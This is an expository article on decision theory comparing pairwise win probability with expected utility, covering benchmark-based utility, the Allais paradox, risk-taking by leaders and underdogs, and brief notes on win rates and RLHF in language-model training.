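# Pairwise Win Probability versus Expected Utility as an Objective

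## Expected utility and the probability of winning

Expected utility and pairwise win probability are two measures for ranking options whose results vary. Expected utility is the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Pairwise win probability is the chance that an option's outcome is better than an alternative's. The standard theory of rational choice under risk uses expected utility, while majority voting and much of the testing of language models count wins. The two measures often agree, but they can rank the same options in opposite orders because a win counts the same whether the margin is tiny or enormous.

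Suppose option S is safe, option R offers a small gain with a small chance of disaster, and option J offers a small chance of a jackpot.

| Option | Outcomes | Average | Chance of beating S |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 for certain | 10 | – |
| R | 11 with probability 0.9, −90 with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| J | 9 with probability 0.9, 100 with probability 0.1 | 18.1 | 0.1 |

Someone who wants to beat S should pick R, and someone who wants the highest average should pick J. If R and J are drawn independently, R wins when it yields 11 and J yields 9, which happens 81% of the time. Ranking the options by pairwise wins gives R, S, J, while ranking them by average gives J, S, R. Changing R's worst outcome from −90 to −9,000 lowers its average to −890.1, but R still beats S nine times in ten.

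### Lotteries and utility

Decision theorists call S, R and J *lotteries*. A lottery is an option whose outcome is uncertain, described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities; a certain outcome such as S counts as a lottery with a single entry. The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how good it is in the eyes of the person choosing. For a lottery L with outcomes o₁, o₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the *expected utility* is

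EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

The numbers in the table are utilities, so its averages are expected utilities. Sums of money would need to be converted to utilities before averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, in which paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, because the same prizes are worth different amounts to them.

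Averaging utilities makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful. *Ordinal* information specifies which of two things is better; *cardinal* information also specifies by how much. The same encyclopedia entry illustrates why this matters with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Walking dry without the umbrella is best, walking dry with it is second, and getting wet is worst. If these outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0, carrying the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If they have utilities 8, 4 and 2, carrying it has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The order of the outcomes is the same in both cases, but carrying the umbrella has the higher expected utility only in the first.

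Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to measure how much more someone prefers one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. If we gave Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, Bangkok would have utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

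Utility in this sense is like temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but if one temperature difference is larger than another in Celsius, it is also larger in Fahrenheit. Similarly, if u represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. These preferences therefore don't make utilities comparable between people. Two travellers can have the same preferences, including between lotteries, even if one has always dreamed of going to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

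### What the axioms assume

This way of measuring utility works only if the traveller values lotteries at their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied the missing argument for this assumption in 1944 with a four-axiom theorem about preferences between lotteries.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the person likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, then the person likes C at least as much as A.
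- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it spoils a gamble.
- Independence: if the person likes B at least as much as A, this stays true when each becomes one branch of a larger lottery whose other branch is the same. Suppose a coin decides, and tails brings C either way. Then the choice should turn only on what heads brings.

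A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Expected utility rests mainly on the independence axiom, which lets each outcome contribute its utility times its probability, whatever else might have happened instead. People are known to violate this axiom. In a case that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. Removing the $2,400 on those 66 tickets from both options leaves a choice between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and here many people choose the $2,500. Both options changed in the same way, so independence rules out the switch, and no utility function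 can reproduce it. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the people are making a mistake or the axiom is wrong.

Completeness has also drawn doubts, including from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved the theorem. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes them calling it "very dubious" whether the postulate is an appropriate idealization of reality. The justification for expected utility is therefore strong for anyone who accepts all four axioms, but weaker for anyone who doubts independence or completeness.

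### Counting wins

The *win probability*, or win rate, of X against Y is the chance that X's outcome is preferable to Y's, with a tie counting as half a win:

W(X, Y) = P(X better than Y) + ½ P(X and Y equally good)

Splitting ties this way makes the two sides' win probabilities add up to one and gives any lottery a win probability of exactly one half against an independent copy of itself. Not all comparison data allows ties. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, like the one the public rating site LMArena uses, with the eight-point scale behind early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which forced every judge to pick a side. If judges with no preference pick at random, the forced choice also gives each side half a win on average.

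When W(X, Y) is above one half, X *pairwise dominates* Y. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (Montes, Miranda and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "statistical preference" for the weak form of this relation, a win probability of at least one half. In the opening example, R pairwise dominates S and J, and S pairwise dominates J, so the relation ranks all three. Other sets of lotteries produce cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, so the relation is not always transitive.

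Calculating win probability requires ranking the outcomes but not assigning them numerical utilities. Carrying the umbrella gives the better result when it rains and the worse one when it does not, so its win probability is 0.6 under both scorings above, even though the order of the expected utilities reversed. Montes and colleagues note that the relation is of particular interest for outcomes on a qualitative scale, which may have no numerical values to average.

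In another respect, win probability needs more information than expected utility. We can calculate R's expected utility without knowing anything about J, but to calculate how often R beats J, we also need the joint distribution of their outcomes. The 81% figure assumes independent draws. If a single draw settles both lotteries, R wins 90% of the time when its disaster always coincides with J's jackpot and 80% when the two never coincide, even though the probabilities within each lottery are unchanged.

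### Chance events, tasks and people

A win rate can be a share of chance events, tasks or people. In the example so far, R beats S on nine draws in ten. Similarly, one language model might give a slightly better answer than another on 90 of 100 prompts and a disastrous one on the other ten, or 90 of 100 residents might gain a little from a new road while ten lose their homes. With R's numbers, each case has a win rate of 0.9 and an average far below that of the alternative.

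A reported win rate may well mix several kinds of variation. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define a language model's win rate as an average over prompts, the model's possible responses, and the responses of a chosen opponent, which they call the anchor. The preference between two given responses can also be a probability, for instance because judges disagree. A model with a win rate of 0.6 might therefore be preferred by 60% of judges on every prompt, or by every judge on 60% of prompts.

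The three cases do differ in what an average requires. One person choosing between R and S has a single utility scale for all the draws, but a hundred residents have a hundred scales, and their preferences don't determine how to weigh one person's lost home against another's shorter drive. Voting avoids this problem because each resident only has to rank the alternatives. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes pairwise majority contests in which each voter adds one to the count of the alternative they rank higher. Averaging across tasks raises a milder version of the problem, since someone has to decide how a bad answer about medicine compares with a dull poem.

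### Where the two measures agree

If both outcomes are certain and measured on one scale, the option with the higher utility always wins and also has the higher average. This can fail when the options affect several people differently. A road whose effect on each resident is certain can still win a vote 90 to 10 while lowering average welfare.

Agreement also extends to some uncertain options. X *stochastically dominates* Y when X has at least as high a chance as Y of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. For instance, if R's disaster of −90 were replaced with a 10, the new lottery would dominate S, because it would always reach 10 and would reach 11 nine times in ten. According to the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), the relation is popular among economists because a shift to a dominant lottery benefits everyone who prefers more to less and ranks lotteries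 by expected utility, whatever their exact utilities. The converse also holds, as *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* points out. If X has the higher expected utility for every increasing utility function, then X stochastically dominates Y.

For independent lotteries, stochastic dominance also guarantees a win probability of at least one half. Against a fixed level t, the win probability of X is P(X > t) + ½P(X = t), which equals ½[P(X > t) + P(X ≥ t)]. If X dominates Y, both probabilities in the brackets are at least as high for X as for an independent copy of Y, so X does at least as well as the copy against every t. Averaging over the levels that Y might yield shows that X also does at least as well as the copy against Y. The copy's win probability against Y is one half by symmetry, so X's is at least one half.

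The averaging step requires independence, because X's chances must stay the same whatever Y turns out to be. Without independence the result can fail, as a small counterexample from Montes and colleagues shows. The pair (X, Y) is (0, 0.5) with probability 0.2, (1, 1) with probability 0.5, and (0.5, 0), (1, 0) or (0.5, 1) with probability 0.1 each. Taken separately, X and Y are the same lottery. But Y comes out ahead with probability 0.3 and X with probability 0.2, so Y has a win probability of 0.55. If X's worst outcome is raised from 0 to 0.1, X stochastically dominates Y and has the higher average, but Y's win probability is still 0.55.

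None of S, R and J stochastically dominates another, which is why the measures could rank them differently. The measures would come to agree if each option were played many times and the totals compared. Over a hundred independent rounds, S collects 1,000. R exceeds 1,000 only if it avoids disaster in every round, since a single disaster leaves it at 999, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 38,000. J exceeds 1,000 if it hits at least two jackpots, which happens with probability 0.9997. This is because, by the law of large numbers, the average gain per trial over many similar and independent trials almost certainly ends up close to the expected value.

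Some defenders of expected utility rest their case on that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the obvious objections that people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and that successive trials often affect one another, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. The right choice also depends on what is rewarded. Someone who receives a prize for each round won, and nothing for the total, should keep choosing R over S however many rounds there are.

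### Learning from comparisons

Developers who train language models on human judgement mostly collect comparisons: a person reads two responses to a prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns these picks into scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Equal scores give a win probability of one half. The assumption is strong. Zhang and Ranganath note that if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability 0.778. A single score also cannot represent cycles, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this as the motive for Nash learning, a method based on games.

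A *policy* is a rule, such as a language model, that gives a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers take a model that already follows instructions, fit r to human comparisons, and then train the policy π to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

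π₀ is a reference policy, usually the model at the start of this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over π's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). It is zero when the policies match. The *KL penalty* is β times this divergence, and it discourages π from moving away from π₀. The penalty is used because r only approximates what people want, and optimizing it too strongly produces a policy that exploits its errors. A larger β keeps π closer to π₀.

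## Beating a fixed benchmark as a form of expected utility

A *benchmark* is what an option has to match or beat. It can be certain, like a sales target, or random, like the score of a randomly chosen rival. A benchmark is fixed if it stays the same whichever option someone chooses. If it is also independent of the options, the chance of matching or beating it is an expected utility, so someone who maximizes that chance is maximizing expected utility.

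To see this, let option X yield xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and let F be the cumulative distribution function of the benchmark B, so that F(x) is the probability that B comes out at x or lower. When X yields xᵢ, it matches or beats B with probability F(xᵢ). This step uses independence, which ensures that X's outcome carries no information about B. Weighting each case by its probability gives

P(X ≥ B) = p₁F(x₁) + p₂F(x₂) + … = E[F(X)]

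The right-hand side is the formula for expected utility with F in place of u. Since F never falls as x rises, it is a possible utility function for someone who never prefers less to more. The formula counts a tie as a win. To count a tie as half a win, we replace F(x) with ½[P(B < x) + P(B ≤ x)], which also never falls as x rises. The two versions differ only if B can equal one of X's outcomes.

A win against any single draw of the benchmark B counts the same whatever its margin. But a higher outcome beats more of the possible draws, so the size of the outcome matters when we average over them. Raising an outcome from x to y increases the win probability by F(y) − F(x), the probability that B falls above x but no higher than y. The increase is zero if B never falls in that range.

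### Utility functions as benchmarks

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that the argument also runs in the other direction. Suppose someone satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and has a continuous, increasing utility function u that lies between a lowest value u₀ and a highest value u₁. Define

F(x) = (u(x) − u₀) / (u₁ − u₀)

This rescaling leaves the person's preferences unchanged. F now rises from 0 to 1, so it is the distribution function of some random benchmark, which we can take to be independent of every lottery on offer. The person therefore ranks lotteries as if maximizing the probability of beating this benchmark.

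The traveller assigns utility 0 to Amsterdam, 3/4 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff. The corresponding benchmark is Bangkok with probability 3/4 and Cardiff with probability 1/4. Amsterdam never matches or beats this benchmark, Bangkok does with probability 3/4, and Cardiff always does. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam also matches or beats it with probability 3/4, so the traveller is indifferent between that lottery and Bangkok.

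On this reading, checking whether a trip matches the benchmark only requires ranking the destinations, so nobody has to assign each city a cardinal utility. The utilities come from the benchmark's probabilities. Cardiff's utility exceeds Bangkok's by 1/4 because the benchmark is Cardiff a quarter of the time. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe the result as "a cardinal measure of an ordinal assessment".

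The utility function must be bounded. Logarithmic utility, which gives every doubling of wealth the same value, has no upper limit, so no single benchmark reproduces it for all levels of wealth. A benchmark can reproduce it over a limited range, such as 1 to 100 ducats. The benchmark's cumulative distribution is then F(x) = log x / log 100, which makes it as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Castagnoli and Li Calzi consider this enough, since realistic prizes have limits. They add that an unbounded utility function gives some lotteries infinite expected utility, which conflicts with the completeness axiom.

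It is less clear what the benchmark might be in a person's life. Castagnoli and Li Calzi proposed three readings, but found none completely convincing: the uncertain value of walking away from the gamble and doing something else, a minimum that the person must reach without knowing exactly where it lies, or the prize that someone in their position could fairly expect. Observing people's choices cannot settle the matter either. LiCalzi (1999) points out in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty* that the two procedures fit exactly the same observed behaviour, so the theorem gives no evidence that people have benchmarks in mind.

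### How the choice of benchmark changes the ranking

The options from the opening example show how much win probability depends on the benchmark. S yields 10 for certain, R yields 11 but −90 one time in ten, and J yields 9 but 100 one time in ten. The table gives each option's win probability against four independent benchmarks, counting ties as half a win.

| Benchmark | S | R | J | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
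| 10 for certain | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | R, S, J |
| A copy of R | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.19 | R, J, S |
| A copy of J | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 | S, R, J |
| Any level from −90 to 100, equally likely | 0.526 | 0.478 | 0.569 | J, S, R |

The last row has the same ranking as the averages because a uniform benchmark that covers all the outcomes makes F a straight line over their range, so applying F only rescales the averages.

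Suppose R's disaster changes from −90 to −9,000 while the four benchmarks stay the same. R's win probability against the copy of R falls from 0.5 to 0.495, because its disaster now loses to the copy's disaster instead of tying with it. The other rows don't change, since R's disaster already lost to those benchmarks every time. The size of the disaster matters more only if the benchmark sometimes falls between −90 and −9,000. If we extend the lower end of the uniform benchmark to −9,000, R's win probability becomes 0.891, against 0.990 for S and 0.991 for J.

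Someone who plays to beat a fixed, independent benchmark therefore satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This person is already maximizing an expectation, so an expected-utility maximizer can disagree with them only about which utility function to use. The benchmark's distribution determines that function, which matches the values of a contestant who cares only about winning. For a patient choosing a treatment, however, the spread of results under an older treatment probably doesn't measure how much each extra year of life is worth. Developers who train a language model to beat a fixed opponent also face the question of whether the benchmark's utility function matches their own values.

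Castagnoli and Li Calzi show that X stochastically dominates Y, or is the same lottery, if and only if X is at least as likely as Y to match or beat each independent benchmark.

### Reading risk attitudes from the benchmark

The slope of F at any level is the benchmark's probability density there. Where the density falls as outcomes improve, each further gain adds less to the chance of winning than the one before, so F is concave and the person is risk-averse. Where the density rises, F is convex and the person is risk-seeking.

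A standard normal benchmark, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, produces both attitudes. Its density rises up to 0 and falls afterwards, which makes F S-shaped. In each row below, the sure outcome and the gamble have the same average.

| Sure outcome | Win probability | Even gamble | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0 or 2 | 0.739 |
| −1 | 0.159 | −2 or 0 | 0.261 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −1 or 1 | 0.500 |

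Someone who already has 1 adds 0.136 to the chance of winning by moving up to 2 but loses 0.341 by falling to 0, so an even gamble between 0 and 2 is a bad one. It is only as good as a certain outcome of 0.64. At −1, the gain is 0.341 and the loss is 0.136, so the gamble is worth taking. When the gamble is centred on the peak, the gain and loss are equal.

A wider benchmark weakens both tendencies. With a standard deviation of 2, the gamble on 0 or 2 is as good as a sure 0.88. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) apply this to planning in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*. People who are less certain of the targets they will have in ten years than of their current ones should expect their later preferences to be less risk-averse above the peak and less risk-seeking below it.

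Economists measure risk aversion at a point by −u″(x)/u′(x). With F as the utility function and f as its density, this equals −f′(x)/f(x), the rate at which the logarithm of the density falls. For a normal benchmark with mean m and variance v, it is (x − m)/v, so risk aversion grows with distance above the mean. For an exponential benchmark, it is constant. In *The Pearson System of Utility Functions*, LiCalzi and Sorato (2003) use this link to build utility functions from a family of densities that Karl Pearson devised in the 1890s. These functions are concave, convex, S-shaped or reverse S-shaped, and they include most of the standard ones in economics.

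Other benchmarks are easier to read:

- A uniform benchmark gives risk neutrality within its range but not across its edges. If it runs from 0 to 100, a sure 90 wins with probability 0.9, while an even gamble on 70 or 110 wins with probability 0.85. The 10 points above 100 are wasted.
- A certain benchmark gives a step: utility is 0 below the target and 1 from the target upwards. According to *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013), an investor with a given budget who wants the best chance of reaching such a target should follow what is essentially an all-or-nothing strategy. Money beyond the target adds nothing, and neither does money that falls short of it. Depending on where the target lies, a step can favour high or low variance.
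- A benchmark whose density falls throughout gives risk aversion everywhere. Castagnoli and Li Calzi compare such a person to a believer in Murphy's law, since the worst outcomes are the likeliest ones for the benchmark.

The S-shape interests psychologists because it resembles the value function in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose under risk. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, avoiding risk over gains and seeking it over losses. A benchmark whose distribution peaks at the person's current wealth would produce this pattern. *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) describes an adaptive process through which someone who always has this attitude in the short run can still learn to make risk-neutral choices.

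Prospect theory also holds that losses weigh more than equal gains. LiCalzi observes that this requires the benchmark to be more likely to land just below the reference point than just above it. The lognormal benchmark that Bordley and LiCalzi suggest for this purpose has a long upper tail and produces the opposite effect. If it peaks at 1 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, its density is 92% of the maximum at 1.5 but only 79% at 0.5, so a gain from the peak weighs more than an equal loss. A single peak can explain why risk attitudes switch at the reference point, but explaining loss aversion requires a further assumption about the benchmark's shape.

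### Targets in decision analysis

Bordley and LiCalzi extended the equivalence to Leonard Savage's version of expected utility, in which the probabilities are the chooser's own beliefs. They also proposed a use for it in decision analysis. Analysts who help people and organizations make choices under uncertainty usually begin by estimating a utility function, but Bordley and LiCalzi suggested asking about targets instead. A client could draw a curve showing how likely the target is to lie at each level, rather than answer questions about hypothetical gambles. The area under the curve up to x is the utility of x. They argue that many people find targets easier to think about than cardinal utilities, though they leave open how hard it is to draw the curve accurately.

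The method distinguishes two kinds of disagreement within a group. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine three executives who place the lowest acceptable profit rate at 8–12%, 9–11% and 10–14%. If each considers every level in their own range equally likely, they give a profit rate of 11% probabilities of 0.75, 1 and 0.25, respectively, of meeting the target. If all three are estimating a single target for the firm, they can pool their opinions by averaging, which gives 0.67. But the executives might instead have separate targets that they all want to meet. If those targets are independent, the probabilities multiply, and a profit rate of 11% satisfies everyone with probability 0.19. An ordinary utility function for each executive would not show which situation they were in.

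LiCalzi suggests that targets could also make it easier to compare utilities between people, because we can compare one person's probability of meeting a target with another's. This is doubtful, because two travellers with the same preferences have the same benchmark, even if one feels more strongly about Cardiff than the other. Rescaling both utility functions to run from 0 to 1 assumes that the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes is the same for both travellers, which a comparison would have to establish.

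*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that the equivalence can fail when options have several features. Suppose a buyer wants a flat with a garden or a balcony and doesn't care which, or whether it has both. A flat with neither has utility 0 and all others have utility 1. If utility were the chance of matching a benchmark flat on both features, a flat with only a garden would always match, so the benchmark could never have a balcony. By the same reasoning, it could never have a garden. But then a flat with neither would always match as well, so its utility would be 1 rather than 0.

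Analysts can avoid this by stating which combinations of targets are enough. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares these combinations to the ways machines fail. Some systems stop when any part breaks, and others stop only when every part does. The buyer could also rank whole flats by preference instead of comparing them feature by feature, since the original identity needs only a complete ranking of the outcomes.

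### The sure-thing principle and dependent benchmarks

So far the benchmark has been independent of the options. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, worked out which preferences amount to ranking options by their probability of beating a benchmark, without assuming this independence. They describe an option by what it yields in each possible state of the world, such as a boom or a recession.

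The main condition is Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If two options yield the same in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what they yield there. Suppose two investments pay the same in a boom and differ only in a recession. Someone who prefers one of them should still prefer it if both boom payoffs rise by the same amount. The principle is the independence axiom's counterpart for options described by states.

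The theorem applies to complete, transitive and continuous preferences for more over less, with at least three states that matter to the person. Such preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle exactly when some benchmark B and some probabilities exist for which the person always prefers the option with the higher P(X ≥ B). Writing X(s) for what X yields in state s, and Fₛ for the distribution of B in that state, we have

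P(X ≥ B) = sum over states of P(s) · Fₛ(X(s))

Economists call this state-dependent expected utility. The utility function can vary from state to state, but each state still contributes its own term, which doesn't depend on what the option yields in other states.

To recover a single utility function, Castagnoli and LiCalzi replace the sure-thing principle with a stronger condition, *tradeoff consistency*. If, in one state, having 20 rather than 10 makes up for the same disadvantage as having 50 rather than 30, the two improvements must also be equivalent in every other state that matters. The benchmark is then independent of the options, every Fₛ is the same, and the sum reduces to E[F(X)].

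When the target and an option's outcome are dependent, the option's possible outcomes and their probabilities no longer determine its value. Bordley and LiCalzi use inflation as an example, and we add numbers here. Inflation is equally likely to be 6% or 0%, and a saver needs a return of 8% in the first case and 2% in the second. Fund M returns 9% when inflation is high and 3% when it is low, while fund N does the reverse. The funds have the same possible returns with the same probabilities, so each would succeed with probability 0.75 against an independent target that is equally likely to be 8% or 2%. Against the saver's actual target, however, M always succeeds and N succeeds half the time.

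In this case, restating the problem in terms of returns after inflation removes the dependence. The target is then always 2%, M always returns 3%, and N returns −3% or 9%. The saver now compares two different lotteries against a fixed target, so ordinary expected utility applies. Bordley and LiCalzi recommend such restatements where they exist, but not every kind of dependence has one. For instance, when the benchmark is a rival's result, correlation with the rival may be part of what the player is choosing.

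In all these cases the benchmark stays the same across the options and choices being compared. If each option has its own benchmark, preferences can form cycles. If the benchmark changes from one set of options to another, choices can also violate the sure-thing principle, which is how LiCalzi explains the choices in Allais's example. If the target is at first equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $2,500, the certain $2,400 meets it with probability 0.96, slightly less than the 0.9636 for the option that pays nothing on one ticket.

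But an offer of $2,400 for certain may lead people to expect that much. If there is at least about a 0.27 probability that the target becomes exactly $2,400, and it otherwise stays as it was, the certain option is more likely to meet the target. LiCalzi calculated this figure from the choices that needed explaining, not from measurements of anyone's target. Neither option in the other pair offers a certain amount, so the target keeps its original distribution. The option of $2,500 on 33 tickets then meets the target with probability 0.33, and $2,400 on 34 tickets meets it with probability 0.3264, so people choose the $2,500.

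## When playing to win favours high or low variance

A player can improve the odds of beating a rival without getting better on average, sometimes by taking more risk and sometimes by taking less. It can also matter whether the player's choices succeed and fail together with the rival's. What helps depends mainly on who is ahead.

### Two normal scores

Suppose the scores X and Y are jointly normal with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ. X wins when X − Y is above zero. This difference is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance

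s² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

so the win probability is

W(X, Y) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Ties have probability zero unless s is zero.

If X is behind, the fraction is negative, so a larger s brings it closer to zero and raises the win probability towards one half. If X is ahead, a larger s lowers the win probability towards one half. The underdog therefore benefits from making the difference between the scores vary as much as possible, which usually means more variance and less correlation with the rival, while the leader benefits from the reverse. If the means are equal, the win probability is one half whatever the variances and correlation.

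The table sets the rival's standard deviation at 1.

| Own standard deviation | Correlation | One point behind | One point ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.376 | 0.624 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.304 | 0.696 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.987 |

An underdog can improve their chance of winning by accepting a lower mean score in return for higher variance. For example, an underdog who gives up half a point of mean to raise their standard deviation from 1 to 3 goes from 1 point behind to 1.5, but their probability of winning rises from 0.240 to 0.318. The same increase in standard deviation helps them win as long as it lowers their mean by less than about 1.24 points. Someone who wanted the highest average score would not give up any of their mean for extra variance.

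With a positive correlation, raising one's own variance doesn't always increase s. The variance s² is smallest when σ₁ = ρσ₂, because X then tracks Y most closely. At a correlation of 0.9, an underdog one point behind who raises their standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts their win probability from 0.089 to 0.011. For the same reason, a leader's safest choice may be to copy the rival rather than avoid risk. A fund manager one point ahead who moves into cash still loses if the rival's fund does well enough, and wins with probability 0.841. If the manager buys exactly what the rival holds, the two funds rise and fall together and the lead is safe.

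### Leaders and underdogs in practice

*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (2004) extends the rule to contests with several rounds. A contestant with a low mean, a large handicap or poor earlier results should maximize variability, and one in a strong position should minimize it, although intermediate levels are sometimes best. In *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010), pairs of laboratory subjects chose between a safe and a risky strategy. In the paper's model, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on the correlation between the two players' risky outcomes. Most subjects behaved roughly as the model predicts.

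Weightlifting offers evidence from professionals, because lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it. Choosing a heavier weight raises both the possible score and the chance of failing. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. The announced weight rose by 1.8 kg from first place to sixth, which is half the average increase between two rounds. It fell again below sixth place, and beyond seventeenth it was no higher than the leader's.

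Genakos and Pagliero note that catching up becomes less likely further down the ranking. In the normal formula, the gain from higher variance also rises and then falls as the deficit grows. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 3 adds 0.136 to the win probability of someone one point behind, 0.185 at two points and only 0.057 at five, so a small drawback to taking risks could deter those who are far behind. Caution may not be the only reason leaders announced lighter weights, however. The athletes were at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. Leaders who expected to struggle would have had reason to choose lighter weights even without a lead to protect.

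### Skew

The rule for leaders and underdogs depends on the symmetry of the normal distribution. Suppose the rival scores 0 for certain. A lottery that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise has mean 0 and variance 9, and it wins with probability 0.9. Its mirror image, which yields −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 otherwise, has the same mean and variance but wins with probability 0.1. R and J in the opening example differ in the same way.

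An underdog whose score is normally distributed can never win more than half the time, but one whose score is skewed can. A lottery that yields 1 with probability 0.999 and −1,000,000 otherwise has an average of about −999, yet it beats a sure 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000. Since the size of a loss doesn't count, a player can push the win probability close to 1 however low the mean is, as long as large enough losses are possible. The win probability can be high even when losses are limited. At fair odds, a gambler with 100 who only needs to finish 1 ahead can do so with probability 100/101 by accepting a 1/101 chance of losing everything.

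Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, used skew to challenge an old conjecture that winner-take-all competition breeds risk-takers. In their model, each player inherits a choice of lottery, chance sorts the players into groups, and only the player with the highest outcome in each group has offspring. Take groups of two and three lotteries with an average of 1:

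- a sure 1
- 1.5 with probability 2/3, and 0 otherwise
- 2.5 with probability 1/3, and 0.25 otherwise

Evolution favours the second lottery over the sure 1 because the lottery wins two times in three. It favours the sure 1 over the third lottery because there the sure 1 wins two times in three. Both lotteries are riskier than the sure 1, but the more common outcome is above 1 in the second lottery and below 1 in the third.

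### How outcomes pair up

When outcomes are dependent, one of two identical lotteries can win far more often than the 55% in the earlier counterexample. Let X be the roll of a fair die, and let Y equal X − 1, except that Y is 6 when X is 1.

| X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

X and Y are each equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, so they have the same expected utility under every utility function. Yet X beats Y in five of the six states. With a hundred-sided die and the same shift, X would beat Y in 99 of the 100 states.

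The normal model cannot produce this advantage, since it gives equal means a win probability of one half at any correlation. The correlation between X and Y is only 1/7, and the advantage comes from the finer pattern in how their outcomes pair up. Neither die is skewed, but the difference X − Y is, because it equals 1 with probability 5/6 and −5 with probability 1/6.

The six states could equally be six people. Suppose that their incomes are 1 to 6 under policy X, and that policy Y raises the poorest person's income to 6 and lowers everyone else's by 1. The distribution of incomes is the same under both policies, but if people vote for the policy that gives them the higher income, X wins by five votes to one.

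### Many rivals

To beat several rivals, a player must beat the best of them. If n independent rivals have scores with the same continuous distribution function F, a score of x beats them all with probability F(x)ⁿ. The best rival score is a random benchmark, and a player who aims to come first maximizes expected utility with Fⁿ as the utility function.

Each extra rival makes risk more attractive. With f as the density of F, the measure of risk aversion from the previous section becomes

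−u″(x)/u′(x) = −f′(x)/f(x) − (n − 1) f(x)/F(x)

The first term is the risk aversion against a single rival. The second lowers it by f(x)/F(x) for each additional rival, at any score x the rivals might reach. The next table compares a sure score of 1 with a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 2 when the rivals' scores are standard normal.

| Number of rivals | Win probability of a sure 1 | Win probability of the gamble |
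|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
| 4 | 0.501 | 0.487 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 0.461 |
| 10 | 0.178 | 0.398 |

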